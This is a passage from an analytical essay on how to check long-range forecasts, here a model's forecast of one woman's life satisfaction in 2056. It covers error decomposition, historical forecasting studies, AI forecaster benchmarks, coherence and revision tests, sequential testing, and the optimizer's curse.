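Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which equals the error from always predicting the average. Discrimination is the part of that variance the forecasts account for. Miscalibration is the error from systematic mistakes, such as forecasting 2% whenever the outcome averages 3%.

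Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, applied this to US inflation forecasts from 1991 to 2019. The forecasts came from a quarterly survey of professional economists, and Pohle used the median answer:

| Quarters ahead | Mean squared error | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current quarter) | 1.28 | 3.47 | 2.39 | 0.20 |
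| 1 | 3.41 | 3.47 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 3.56 | 3.47 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3.52 | 3.47 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 3.47 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

(The terms are estimates, so some rows don't add up exactly.)

The economists' forecasts accounted for 69% of the variance in the current quarter, which was half over when they answered, and about 3% in the next one. Miscalibration was nearly the same a year ahead (0.19) as in the current quarter (0.20), so anyone who checked only calibration would have thought the two sets of forecasts equally good.

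The economists may not have been at fault. A standard statistical model did much worse, so perhaps very little about next quarter's inflation is predictable. Life satisfaction changes far more slowly than quarterly inflation, so a wellbeing model should lose its information more slowly. But it can still lose that information over a longer period without the calibration figures showing it.

Calibration can also worsen at longer horizons. Pohle also examined the Bank of England's forecasts of the level that inflation had a 75% chance of staying below. Discrimination was high at the shortest horizons but fell to about zero by three quarters ahead. From four quarters ahead, miscalibration rose too, which made the forecasts worse than a constant forecast.

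### Two curves that agree for five years

The developer could respond by measuring discrimination at every horizon and extending the trend. Whether that works depends on the shape of the trend, which a few years of data may not reveal.

Take two possible worlds. In one, the correlation between today's wellbeing and wellbeing h years later is 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9ʰ. Part of what makes people differ never fades, and the rest loses a tenth of itself each year. In the other world the correlation is 0.6 × 0.95ʰ, so everything fades, but more slowly. The last column shows roughly how many people a researcher would need at that horizon to tell the two worlds apart, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level:

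| Years ahead | 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9ʰ | 0.6 × 0.95ʰ | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1,700,000 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 29,000 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 2,800 |
| 15 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 900 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 200 |

Today's answer accounts for about 10% of the variance in answers thirty years later in the first world and under 2% in the second. If the woman answers 9 today and the average is 6.75, the best forecast of her answer in five years is 7.8 in both worlds. The best forecast for thirty years ahead is 7.5 in the first and 7.0 in the second. Her actual answer in thirty years would typically differ from either forecast by about 1.7 points, so the gap between the forecasts matters little for her alone, but it matters a great deal for using the model to find the people most at risk of a dissatisfied old age, which the model can barely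 do in the second world.

The same difficulty affects forecast ranges. If a model slightly underestimates how long changes last, its ranges can be nearly the right width after one year and much too narrow after thirty, as the earlier example showed.

Estimates of error growth can also be wrong because forecasters answer different questions at different horizons. The blogger niplav analysed public predictions on Metaculus and PredictionBook. Predictions made long before the outcome were generally less accurate than those made closer to it. But predictions were slightly more accurate on questions that took longer to resolve, although the correlations were close to zero. People probably ask different kinds of questions about the distant future.

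Comparing a wellbeing model's one-year errors among 25-year-olds with its ten-year errors among 50-year-olds would make the errors seem to grow more slowly than they do, because satisfaction is more stable in middle age. Developers can avoid this by following the same people from the same forecast origin and scoring the forecasts at each horizon.

### Other causes take over

Over a year or two, people's answers change because of noise, a bad month, a new job or a breakup. Over thirty years, chronic illness, bereavement and retirement matter more, along with changes that affect a whole generation. A two-year test on 30-year-olds includes hardly any widows, so a model could pass it and still be badly wrong about widowhood.

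Running short tests at every age solves part of this problem. Two-year forecasts for 58-year-olds would show whether the model accurately predicts wellbeing through illness and retirement, and the results would arrive in 2028. But people who are 58 in 2026 were born in 1968, and the woman will not be 58 until 2054. The test would show how retirement affects people under today's pension rules and medicine.

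A test over a few years can't account for causes that don't exist yet. The straight-line forecast of despair among young American women, described earlier, was based on 23 years of data and stayed accurate for two more years before it failed.

### Forecasts that people made decades ago

The most direct evidence would come from old long-range forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Luke Muehlhauser searched for them in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much to rely on its own forecasts of ten years or more. His main finding was that we can learn very little from the historical record.

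Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", without defining "reliable". Others were precise, but nobody had kept the statistics needed to check them. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple benchmark for how hard the question had been. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts and found it hard to learn from the results, for some of the same reasons.

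A forecast of life satisfaction avoids several of these problems. It is a number on a fixed scale, and it can be compared with "no change" and the shrunken forecast. But checking it depends on survey organizations continuing to ask the same question until 2056.

Muehlhauser found one hint in a chart from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest whose questions mostly ran for one to six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. "Superforecasters", the contest's best performers, did much better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. This is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, as Muehlhauser noted, but extending a curve from one year to ten has the same problem as the two worlds above.

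Better evidence comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Forecasters predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which countries' borders would change. The researchers chose these topics to give forecasters a fair chance, since both change slowly and have known causes.

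The table combines their results with figures from their follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024). Discrimination is the AUC, as for Delphi-2M, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecasts | Average miscalibration | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, by specialists | 0.002 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, by other forecasters | 0.003 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
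| Border changes, by both groups | 0.002 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Miscalibration was almost identical in every row, so it could not be used to predict which forecasts would stay accurate. The forecasts that discriminated best between cases at five years lost the least accuracy by 25 years. Squared error grew 2.5 times as fast for forecasts about borders as for those about nuclear weapons. This is one of very few direct tests of whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy, and it supports that link when accuracy is measured by discrimination instead of calibration.

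The support is limited, however, because Tetlock and colleagues collected only 47 sets of forecasts, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only 15 of the 47 came from nuclear specialists. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries whose nuclear status changed. Tetlock and colleagues describe the samples as small and the schedule as rushed.

The horizons also overlap, because the questions asked whether something would happen *within* 5 or 25 years. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so a forecaster who predicted this in 1997 got credit at 5, 10 and 25 years. Part of the apparent skill at 25 years is therefore skill at forecasting one year ahead. A forecast of satisfaction at age 60 can't earn credit from an earlier event in this way, because it is scored only against the answer the person gives at 60.

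The political scientist Daniel Treisman, in a response that Tetlock and colleagues discuss, attributes the gap between the two topics to "causal regularity". A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for them. Borders change for many unrelated reasons. One person's wellbeing seems more like border changes, because there are many ways to end up dissatisfied at 60. The average effect of a severe disability may be closer to the nuclear case, since much of the loss lasted in both the German and the British data.

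### Good records and beliefs about 2100

A good short-run record might at least show whom to believe about the distant future, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament seems to offer a test. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists to forecast threats to humanity, some due within a few years and some by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

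By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individuals were. There was weak evidence that the median beat predicting no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

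The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The rules would have done worse on questions about AI. Participants had forecast four measures of AI progress, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

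The institute then compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so people with good short-run records were about as worried as people with bad ones.

The tournament cannot show whether short-run accuracy predicts long-run accuracy, because it recorded long-run beliefs and nobody will know which of those were right until 2100. Suppose the forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions and those who were inaccurate both put some long-run risk at 5% on average. The correlation between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs would be zero whether 5% was an excellent estimate or a terrible one. If the accurate forecasters had all said 1% and the others 10%, the correlation would have been strong, but it still would not have shown that 1% was right.

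A real relation might also have been hard to detect. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations. Several of the 38 questions were about the same few topics, so one surprise in AI affected many scores.

The result means that people who disagree about 2100 cannot yet use their track records to settle the disagreement. In 2030, when the next set of questions can be checked, the institute plans to compare accuracy over roughly three years with accuracy over eight.

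Wellbeing researchers needn't wait that long to run the test that wasn't possible in the tournament. They could backtest a few dozen models on an old panel, score each at two years and again at twenty, and see whether the ranking holds. It may not. In the fertility backtest described earlier, some methods that forecast best for women near the end of their childbearing years were among the weaker ones for younger women.

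### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people over short periods. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, uses questions from prediction markets and questions generated from economic and other data. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems matched superforecasters, and that one ranked above them on market questions.

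On market questions, the systems can see the market's own price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 527 entries and found that 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by repeating that price. After allowing for the number of entries tested, none scored demonstrably better, though the leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came close to doing so.

The main limitation is that these forecasts can so far be checked only over short periods. In ForecastBench (2025), the systems answer each data question for eight dates, from 7 to 3,650 days ahead. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so their three-year answers will arrive in July 2027 and their ten-year answers in July 2034. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a new system on questions from late 2025, for which only the 7-, 30- and 90-day outcomes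 were available. The system significantly beat a benchmark made of market prices and base rates, but this result covers only three months. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), which also compares people and AI, covers 297 questions, all of which resolved by May 2026.

Even over short periods, the most accurate forecaster can depend on the lead time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with market prices at different times before each event. Some models were more accurate than the market at longer lead times, but market prices adjusted to late news faster and were the most accurate shortly before the event. Someone who scored only the last few hours would have picked the wrong forecaster for longer lead times.

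One way to study how accuracy changes as forecasts reach further ahead is to forecast a simulated world that runs faster than ours. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave AI models a report on a game of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The models forecast the state of the game at seven later points, from 30 to 210 turns ahead, and the researchers then continued the game to check the forecasts.

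For yes-or-no questions, the mean squared error of nine models averaged 0.205 at 30 turns, peaked at 0.287 at 150 turns and was 0.264 at 210. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the models' average at 150 and 210 turns. A calibrated forecaster can't average worse than 0.25, so at least some of the models had become miscalibrated. Each model also gave a level that it thought a civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. A companion analysis found that at the two longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below that level.

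These were models from 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and o3, and stronger ones may do better. The rate at which forecasts got worse in the game also doesn't apply to people, because treasuries can collapse in a war, while life satisfaction tends to return towards its usual level. But the experiment shows that forecasts can go from useful to worse than useless as the horizon grows, and that a good score at the shortest horizon doesn't indicate whether this will happen.

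### What each checkpoint adds

A developer can gain partial trust in a thirty-year forecast by scoring the model at 1, 2, 5 and 10 years. Each result rules out some of the ways the forecast might be wrong.

After one year, the developer can find gross errors, such as forecasts that are half a point too high for everybody or ranges that are far too narrow. The developer can learn almost nothing about the long run from one year, because a correlation of 0.57 could mean that people have changed a lot or that their answers are noisy.

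The correlation after two years helps separate those two explanations. If real change caused the fall from 1 to 0.57 in the first year and continued at the same rate, the correlation would drop to about 0.32 in the second. If it is 0.54 instead, most of the first year's fall was noise or passing moods, and the rest of people's satisfaction is fairly durable.

By the fifth year, mistakes in how the model treats persistence become visible. In the example with slightly too narrow intervals, data from a few hundred people would then be enough to reveal the problem, rather than the many thousands needed after one year.

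A tenth-year score could distinguish the two worlds described above with about 2,800 people, well within the reach of a national panel. But it would take about 100,000 people to distinguish the world with a permanent part from a third world, where the correlation is 0.45 × 0.98ʰ + 0.15 × 0.85ʰ, because the correlations in these two worlds stay within 0.01 of each other through year ten. By year thirty, the correlation is 0.25 in the third world and 0.31 in the world with a permanent part. If these three worlds were the only candidates, ten years of data could therefore narrow the range for year thirty from 0.13–0.31 to 0.25–0.31.

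Older cohorts can help estimate forecast accuracy over the remaining twenty years. The German panel includes people whose satisfaction researchers have followed for thirty years. If forecast errors for the new cohort match those for an older cohort at 1, 2, 5 and 10 years, the older cohort's errors from year 11 to year 30 are a reasonable guide to the new cohort's later errors. This is a better argument than extending a curve, because researchers have observed the older cohort's later years. It fails if the cohorts diverge after the tenth year, and adding participants can't protect against that, since they all live through the same decade.

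The case for trusting a long-range forecast is strongest when the quantity changes slowly and its causes are well understood, as with the lasting effect of a severe disability. But slowly changing quantities are easy to forecast, so a model that forecasts them well may deserve no more credit than the "no change" rule that beat individual forecasters in the tournament. The developer therefore has to show at each checkpoint that the model still beats the shrunken forecast. If its advantage in R² is 0.05 after one year, 0.03 after five and 0.01 after ten, the woman has little reason to prefer its forecast for 2056 to one based on her latest answer and the average.

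## Checks that can be made before the outcome is known

A developer can run some checks before even a one-year checkpoint, because they don't require known outcomes. The developer can compare a model's answers to related questions, follow how its forecasts change as news arrives, and compare forecasts made independently by different forecasters. Each check can expose errors, but a bad forecaster can pass any of them.

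### Forecasts that have to fit together

Probabilities are coherent if they fit together, and this can be checked before the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a woman who is 30 in 2026 a 60% chance of being married at 60. It gives her a 70% chance of answering 7 or more at that age if she is married, and a 50% chance if she is not. Her overall chance of answering 7 or more must then be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 62%. If the model gives 75% when asked for the overall chance directly, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

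In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed checks of this kind for tasks where people can't tell whether a model's answer is right. They found, for example, that GPT-4 forecast sports records that got better and then worse, although a record can only get better. A few rules like this apply to forecasts of people's lives. The woman can't be more likely to reach 65 than to reach 60, or more likely to rate her satisfaction at least 8 than at least 7. But her satisfaction can go up and down, so a model can give her a higher or lower chance of answering 7 at 55 than at 60 without contradicting itself.

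The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets at those odds is guaranteed to make money. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used this result to measure incoherence in 15 language models. They asked the models about future share returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave a 40.00% chance that a return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations and a 38.33% chance that it would fall between 0 and 1. Those add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% for the whole range from −1 to 1. Someone who bet a dollar on each half and a dollar against the whole would gain 3.3 cents whatever the return, or 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

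The guaranteed profit is also a minimum for the model's error. True probabilities are always coherent, and Andrews and Sarkar show that the profit equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be wrong by 1.1 percentage points or more. The profit does not give a maximum error, because a coherent model can still be very wrong, such as one that is certain everyone will answer exactly 7 at age 60.

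### Does coherence go with accuracy?

More coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar, rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. However, the models differed little in accuracy, and some may have been trained on the later share prices.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten rules on questions about events in mid-2024, and violations of some rules correlated with forecasting error much more strongly than violations of others. One rule is that the chance of two events both happening must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. The size of models' violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with their squared error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule in the marriage example, the correlations were only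 0.20 and −0.11. These figures exclude forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, a strategy that would itself pass several of the checks. The researchers also note that part of any correlation arises because better models are both more accurate and more consistent.

Forcing a model to be coherent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one rule, its accuracy didn't reliably improve, and neither did its coherence on other rules. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success. They trained a small language model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts for a group of related questions, together with the reasoning behind each, and to revise them. The table compares several methods with GPT-5.1's original forecasts:

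| Method | Mean squared error | Failure of probabilities to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the extra training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that achieved perfect coherence were less accurate than a plain average of ten runs. Without the reasoning, the trained model's gain shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from evidence that GPT-5.1 had found for one question and could have used for another.

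All these accuracy scores come from questions that resolved quickly, so they don't show whether more coherent forecasts are also more accurate over decades. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028, which will extend the evidence to about four years. Meanwhile, developers should vary their prompts. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, so a model that passes with one prompt may fail with another.

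### Revisions that nobody could have predicted

A model's forecast for 2056 should change when the woman's divorce in 2031 is added to its data. But nobody should be able to predict the direction of such revisions. If the developer can tell in 2026 that next year's forecast will probably be lower, this year's forecast should already be lower.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived a test of whether a forecaster responds correctly to news. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. If the forecaster responds correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

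The proof is short. Let p be today's probability and q next year's. If revisions are unpredictable, the expected value of q is p, so the expected movement is

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p² + p² = E[q²] − p².

The expected reduction in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − p + E[q²] = E[q²] − p².

The two are equal for each year, so they are also equal for any number of years added together.

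Suppose the woman's chance of answering 7 or more at 60 goes from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.5 and up to 0.7 again. The movement is 3 × 0.2², or 0.12, but uncertainty falls by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21.

That path alone proves nothing, because the news may really have changed direction twice, for example if she got engaged, broke it off and then met someone else. A sound model's forecasts might go from 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.3, from 0.7 to 0.5 or 0.9, and from 0.9 to 0.8 or 1, with equal chances each time and with the same pattern mirrored below 0.5. One woman in eight would then follow the path above. After two years, half of all women would be back at 0.5, and they would end with a movement of 0.12 and a reduction of 0.04. The other half would be at 0.9 or 0.1, and they would end with a movement of 0.09 and an average reduction of 0.17. Across all women, movement and reduction would both average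 0.105.

If movement averaged 0.12 over many people and the reduction in uncertainty averaged 0.04, the model would be changing its forecasts much more than the new information justified. Augenblick and Rabin advise using such averages only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 25 paths like the woman's. The paths should also cover different years, since a pandemic could move everyone's forecast at once. In data on more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than reduction. In a large betting market for sports events, the two were nearly equal after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

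Language models may give different probabilities when asked the same question twice, which complicates the test. If each answer contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the movement at every revision but doesn't change the average reduction in uncertainty. Over thirty yearly revisions it would add 0.15, which is large compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.25. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to AI agents and allows for this kind of noise. Averaging several answers each year would reduce the noise.

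A forecast that never changes passes this test, because its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero. A model could therefore ignore everything that happens to the woman after 2026 and still get a perfect score. A model that raises everyone's forecast from 50% to 75% also passes, since the movement and the reduction are both 0.0625. The developer can catch that second error by checking whether revisions average zero.

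*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for another predictable pattern by regressing each revision on the forecast before it. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones. The researchers tracked language models' stated views as the models reasoned step by step, and found positive slopes in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and question type. On forecasting questions, steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts. The average slope on those questions was only 0.037, so a forecast that started 50 percentage points higher than another would gain about 2 more points per step. The study examined how models respond to their own reasoning, which may differ from how they respond to news of a divorce.

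### Revising a number instead of a probability

When the forecast is a rating from 0 to 10, the developer has to compare how far forecasts move with the fall in their stated variance. Suppose each person's forecast for 2056 has a stated standard deviation of 1.7 points in 2026 and 1.6 points in 2031. The variance falls from 2.89 to 2.56, a difference of 0.33. The forecasts should therefore typically have moved by √0.33, or nearly 0.6 points, over the five years. If they have typically moved by 0.1, the stated uncertainty has fallen more than the new information justifies.

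Patton and Timmermann (2012), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, describe further tests for numerical forecasts, some of which need no outcomes. One tests whether forecasts vary less at longer horizons, as good forecasts do. In the illustrative stability model from earlier, answers have a standard deviation of 1.77 points and correlate at 0.46 over five years and 0.35 over thirty. Forecasts based on today's answer should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for 2031 and 0.6 for 2056. If a model's forecasts for 2056 are as spread out as those for 2031, it is probably not pulling the later forecasts close enough to the average. The developer can check this on the day the model makes the forecasts, though a model that predicts the average for everyone would also pass.

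### When independent forecasters agree

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) use agreement between forecasters in place of the missing outcome. They divide people with good track records into two teams that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. Someone who expects the other team to be careful and unbiased has good reason to work out the right answer, because the other team will probably reach it too. The reward also gives people a reason to think hard about questions that no outcome will ever settle, such as how much more satisfied the woman would be at 60 if she moved to another city.

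To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast things like oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. They randomly assigned people to compete for prizes for accuracy, compete for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or enter a draw that ignored their forecasts. The median scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the draw group. Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. Rewarding accuracy worked slightly better when the researchers scored people's full ranges instead of their central forecasts.

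They then asked two teams in the summer of 2020 how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save that year. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can check those rankings directly, but the forecasters also predicted the baseline, the total number of COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Despite the teams' agreement about the policies, the median forecast was 280,000, far below the actual figure of about 379,000.

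Forecasters can also agree for bad reasons. If everyone expects the others to be lazy, each has a reason to give the obvious answer, which for life satisfaction is the national average. A forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't may leave it out because including it would make a match less likely. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, anonymity and rewards for good explanations as remedies. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed.

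Errors that all forecasters share are harder to remedy. Suppose ten models forecast the average satisfaction of the woman's cohort in 2056. Each model's error has a part that all ten share, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and a part of its own, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Someone who used the disagreement among the models to estimate the typical error of their average would get 0.3/√10, or about 0.1 points. The actual typical error is √(0.4² + 0.3²/10), or about 0.41 points. AI models that have learned from much the same text and the same few panels are likely to share much of their error.

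Disagreement between models is easier to interpret. If one model forecasts 5 for the woman and another forecasts 7, at least one will miss her answer by a point or more. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range questions as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. Using it to replace those scores would be risky.

### Keeping forecasts until 2056

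Someone can score a forecast for 2056 only if the forecast and everything needed to interpret it still exist by then. The developer should store the full probability distribution for each person, because a point forecast such as 7 can't be used to check calibration. The developer should also store the scoring rule, the benchmark, and the method for handling people who die or leave the panel. Otherwise, someone in 2056 could choose whichever rule made the model look best.

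The archive also needs the model, its code and its inputs as they stood on the forecast date. Links to outside services aren't enough. Paleka and colleagues tried to test a well-known forecasting system published in February 2024, but they couldn't get it running before their own paper appeared that December because a news service it depended on had changed. Storing the documents a system retrieved would avoid this problem. An independent archive could hold the files and record the date, so nobody could quietly alter a forecast later. Life histories are confidential, so the organisation that runs the panel may be the best place to keep them.

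Researchers in 2056 could also give a stored model from 2026 other people's records from that year and ask for forecasts that nobody had thought to request at the time. As long as nobody had updated the model, it couldn't contain information from later years, so this backtest would avoid the leakage that affects current models.

The archive should also include forecasts for the checkpoints at 1, 2, 5 and 10 years, and for events such as marriage, illness and job loss. For each checkpoint, the developer can write down in advance which results would count against the thirty-year forecast, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

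### Testing every year without raising false alarms

Checking the archive every year with an ordinary statistical test produces too many false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for one look at the data, so a perfectly calibrated model would have a 79% chance of failing at least one of thirty independent yearly tests. Yearly tests that reuse earlier data are less independent, but repeating them still pushes the overall false-alarm rate above 5%.

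*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) uses a method that stays valid however often someone checks the results. It works like a series of bets against the model, starting with a stake of 1. Suppose the model gives people a 50% chance of answering 7 or more, and the tester suspects that the real figure is 40%. The tester multiplies the stake by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, whenever someone answers below 7, and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, whenever someone answers 7 or more. If the model is right, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the tester is right, the stake will take roughly 230 independent outcomes to reach 100. Answers from the same year aren't independent, so the test would need more people than that.

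Grob and colleagues applied the method to monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They based each bet on earlier outcomes rather than on a fixed suspicion. One model's one-month forecasts for the euro area passed a conventional test over the whole period. The sequential test showed that the forecasts were well calibrated for years but became much too confident in late 2022, when the stake began to climb towards ten million. The same type of model gave ranges for the United States that were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s. These errors largely cancelled out over the full period, so the conventional test did not detect them. A wellbeing model could fail in the same way if its ranges were too wide in calm decades and too narrow in turbulent ones.

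The stake can fall even when the model hasn't improved. In the American data, it fell in the early 2000s because the ranges had gone from too wide to too narrow while the tester was still betting that they were too wide.

The method also loses power at longer horizons, because forecasts that look twelve months ahead and are made a month apart cover mostly the same period. Grob and colleagues therefore split those forecasts into twelve sequences without overlaps and bet on each separately. They also raise the threshold for rejecting a model, so the highest stakes reached in the twelve sequences must average about 675 instead of 100. Yearly forecasts made thirty years ahead would need thirty sequences, and the one that starts with the woman's forecast would get its first outcome in 2056 and its second in 2086.

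## What changes when forecasts are used to choose actions

Suppose the woman who is 30 in 2026 asks a model whether to stay or move to another city. It forecasts that she will rate her life satisfaction at 7.4 at age 60 if she moves and 6.9 if she stays, so she moves. To make that choice, she needed to know whether moving is better than staying. The tests described so far only check whether forecasts like these come true, so a model can do well on all of them and still give her bad advice.

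### The life she doesn't lead

Even if she answers 7.4 in 2056, nobody will know how she would have answered had she stayed, as an earlier example showed.

Having more users doesn't solve this. If they all follow the advice to leave, the developer sees no outcomes for people who stay. If only some follow it, they probably differ from those who ignore it.

Randomization can make the two groups comparable. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2016) invited people who were struggling with a decision to a website that tossed a virtual coin for them. Over about a year, he collected 22,511 usable tosses on questions such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go on a diet. He surveyed people two and six months after the toss.

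After two months, people whose coin came up "change" were 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than the others. Levitt estimated the effect of changing by dividing the difference in average happiness between the two groups by the difference in the share who had changed. For example, if the "change" group is 0.1 points happier and 21 percentage points more likely to have changed, the estimated effect is 0.1/0.21, or about 0.48 points. This assumes that the coin affected happiness only through the decision.

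People who made a change were happier than those who didn't in both surveys. But the effect estimated from the coin toss was close to zero at two months and only 0.48 points on a 1-to-10 scale at six months. A model trained on ordinary records would have predicted that making a change raises happiness within two months, although most of that difference came from who chose to change. At six months, all of the benefit came from important decisions, such as quitting a job.

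Levitt's estimates apply only to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them. This restriction suits a developer quite well, because undecided people are the most likely to act on a forecast. The participants were also mostly young, male and highly educated, and far fewer people answered at six months (8,159) than at two months (13,935).

A developer could run a similar trial by randomly choosing which of two options to recommend to undecided users who agree to take part. The trial would have to be large. On important questions, people whose coin toss favored a change were about 12 percentage points more likely to make it in Levitt's study. If changing adds half a point at age 60, the two groups would differ by only 0.12 × 0.5, or 0.06 points. With the usual spread of answers, the developer would need about 27,000 people still answering in 2056 to have an 80% chance of detecting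 that difference.

Natural experiments are events that put people in different circumstances almost by chance, and some happened long enough ago that their long-term outcomes have already occurred. The economists Meier and Stutzer, whom Levitt cites, used the collapse of East Germany, which ended many people's volunteering for reasons unrelated to how satisfied they were. But reunification changed much else at the same time. Moving to Opportunity, a deliberate experiment in the United States, avoids this problem because it assigned housing vouchers by lottery. A developer could give a model only what was known in 1994 and ask it to forecast how much the vouchers would raise wellbeing 10 to 15 years later. A few dozen backtests of this kind would be better evidence about a model's advice than thousands of accurate forecasts of how satisfied people will be, but they can cover only the choices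 that a lottery or historical event happened to assign.

### Why the highest forecast is usually too high

Now suppose the woman is choosing between ten cities, and she would answer 7 at age 60 in any of them. The model's forecasts for the cities have independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 8.54 on average. If she moves to the city with the highest forecast, her answer will therefore be about 1.5 points lower than forecast, on average, even though the model isn't biased about any city.

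Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. The average overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two equally good options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect never favours the chooser. Let V be the forecast for the chosen option and μ its true value, and let V′ and μ′ be the same for the option that is really best. Then

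V − μ ≥ V − μ′ ≥ V′ − μ′,

because μ′ is at least as high as μ, and V is at least as high as V′. The last term averages zero, so V − μ averages zero or more.

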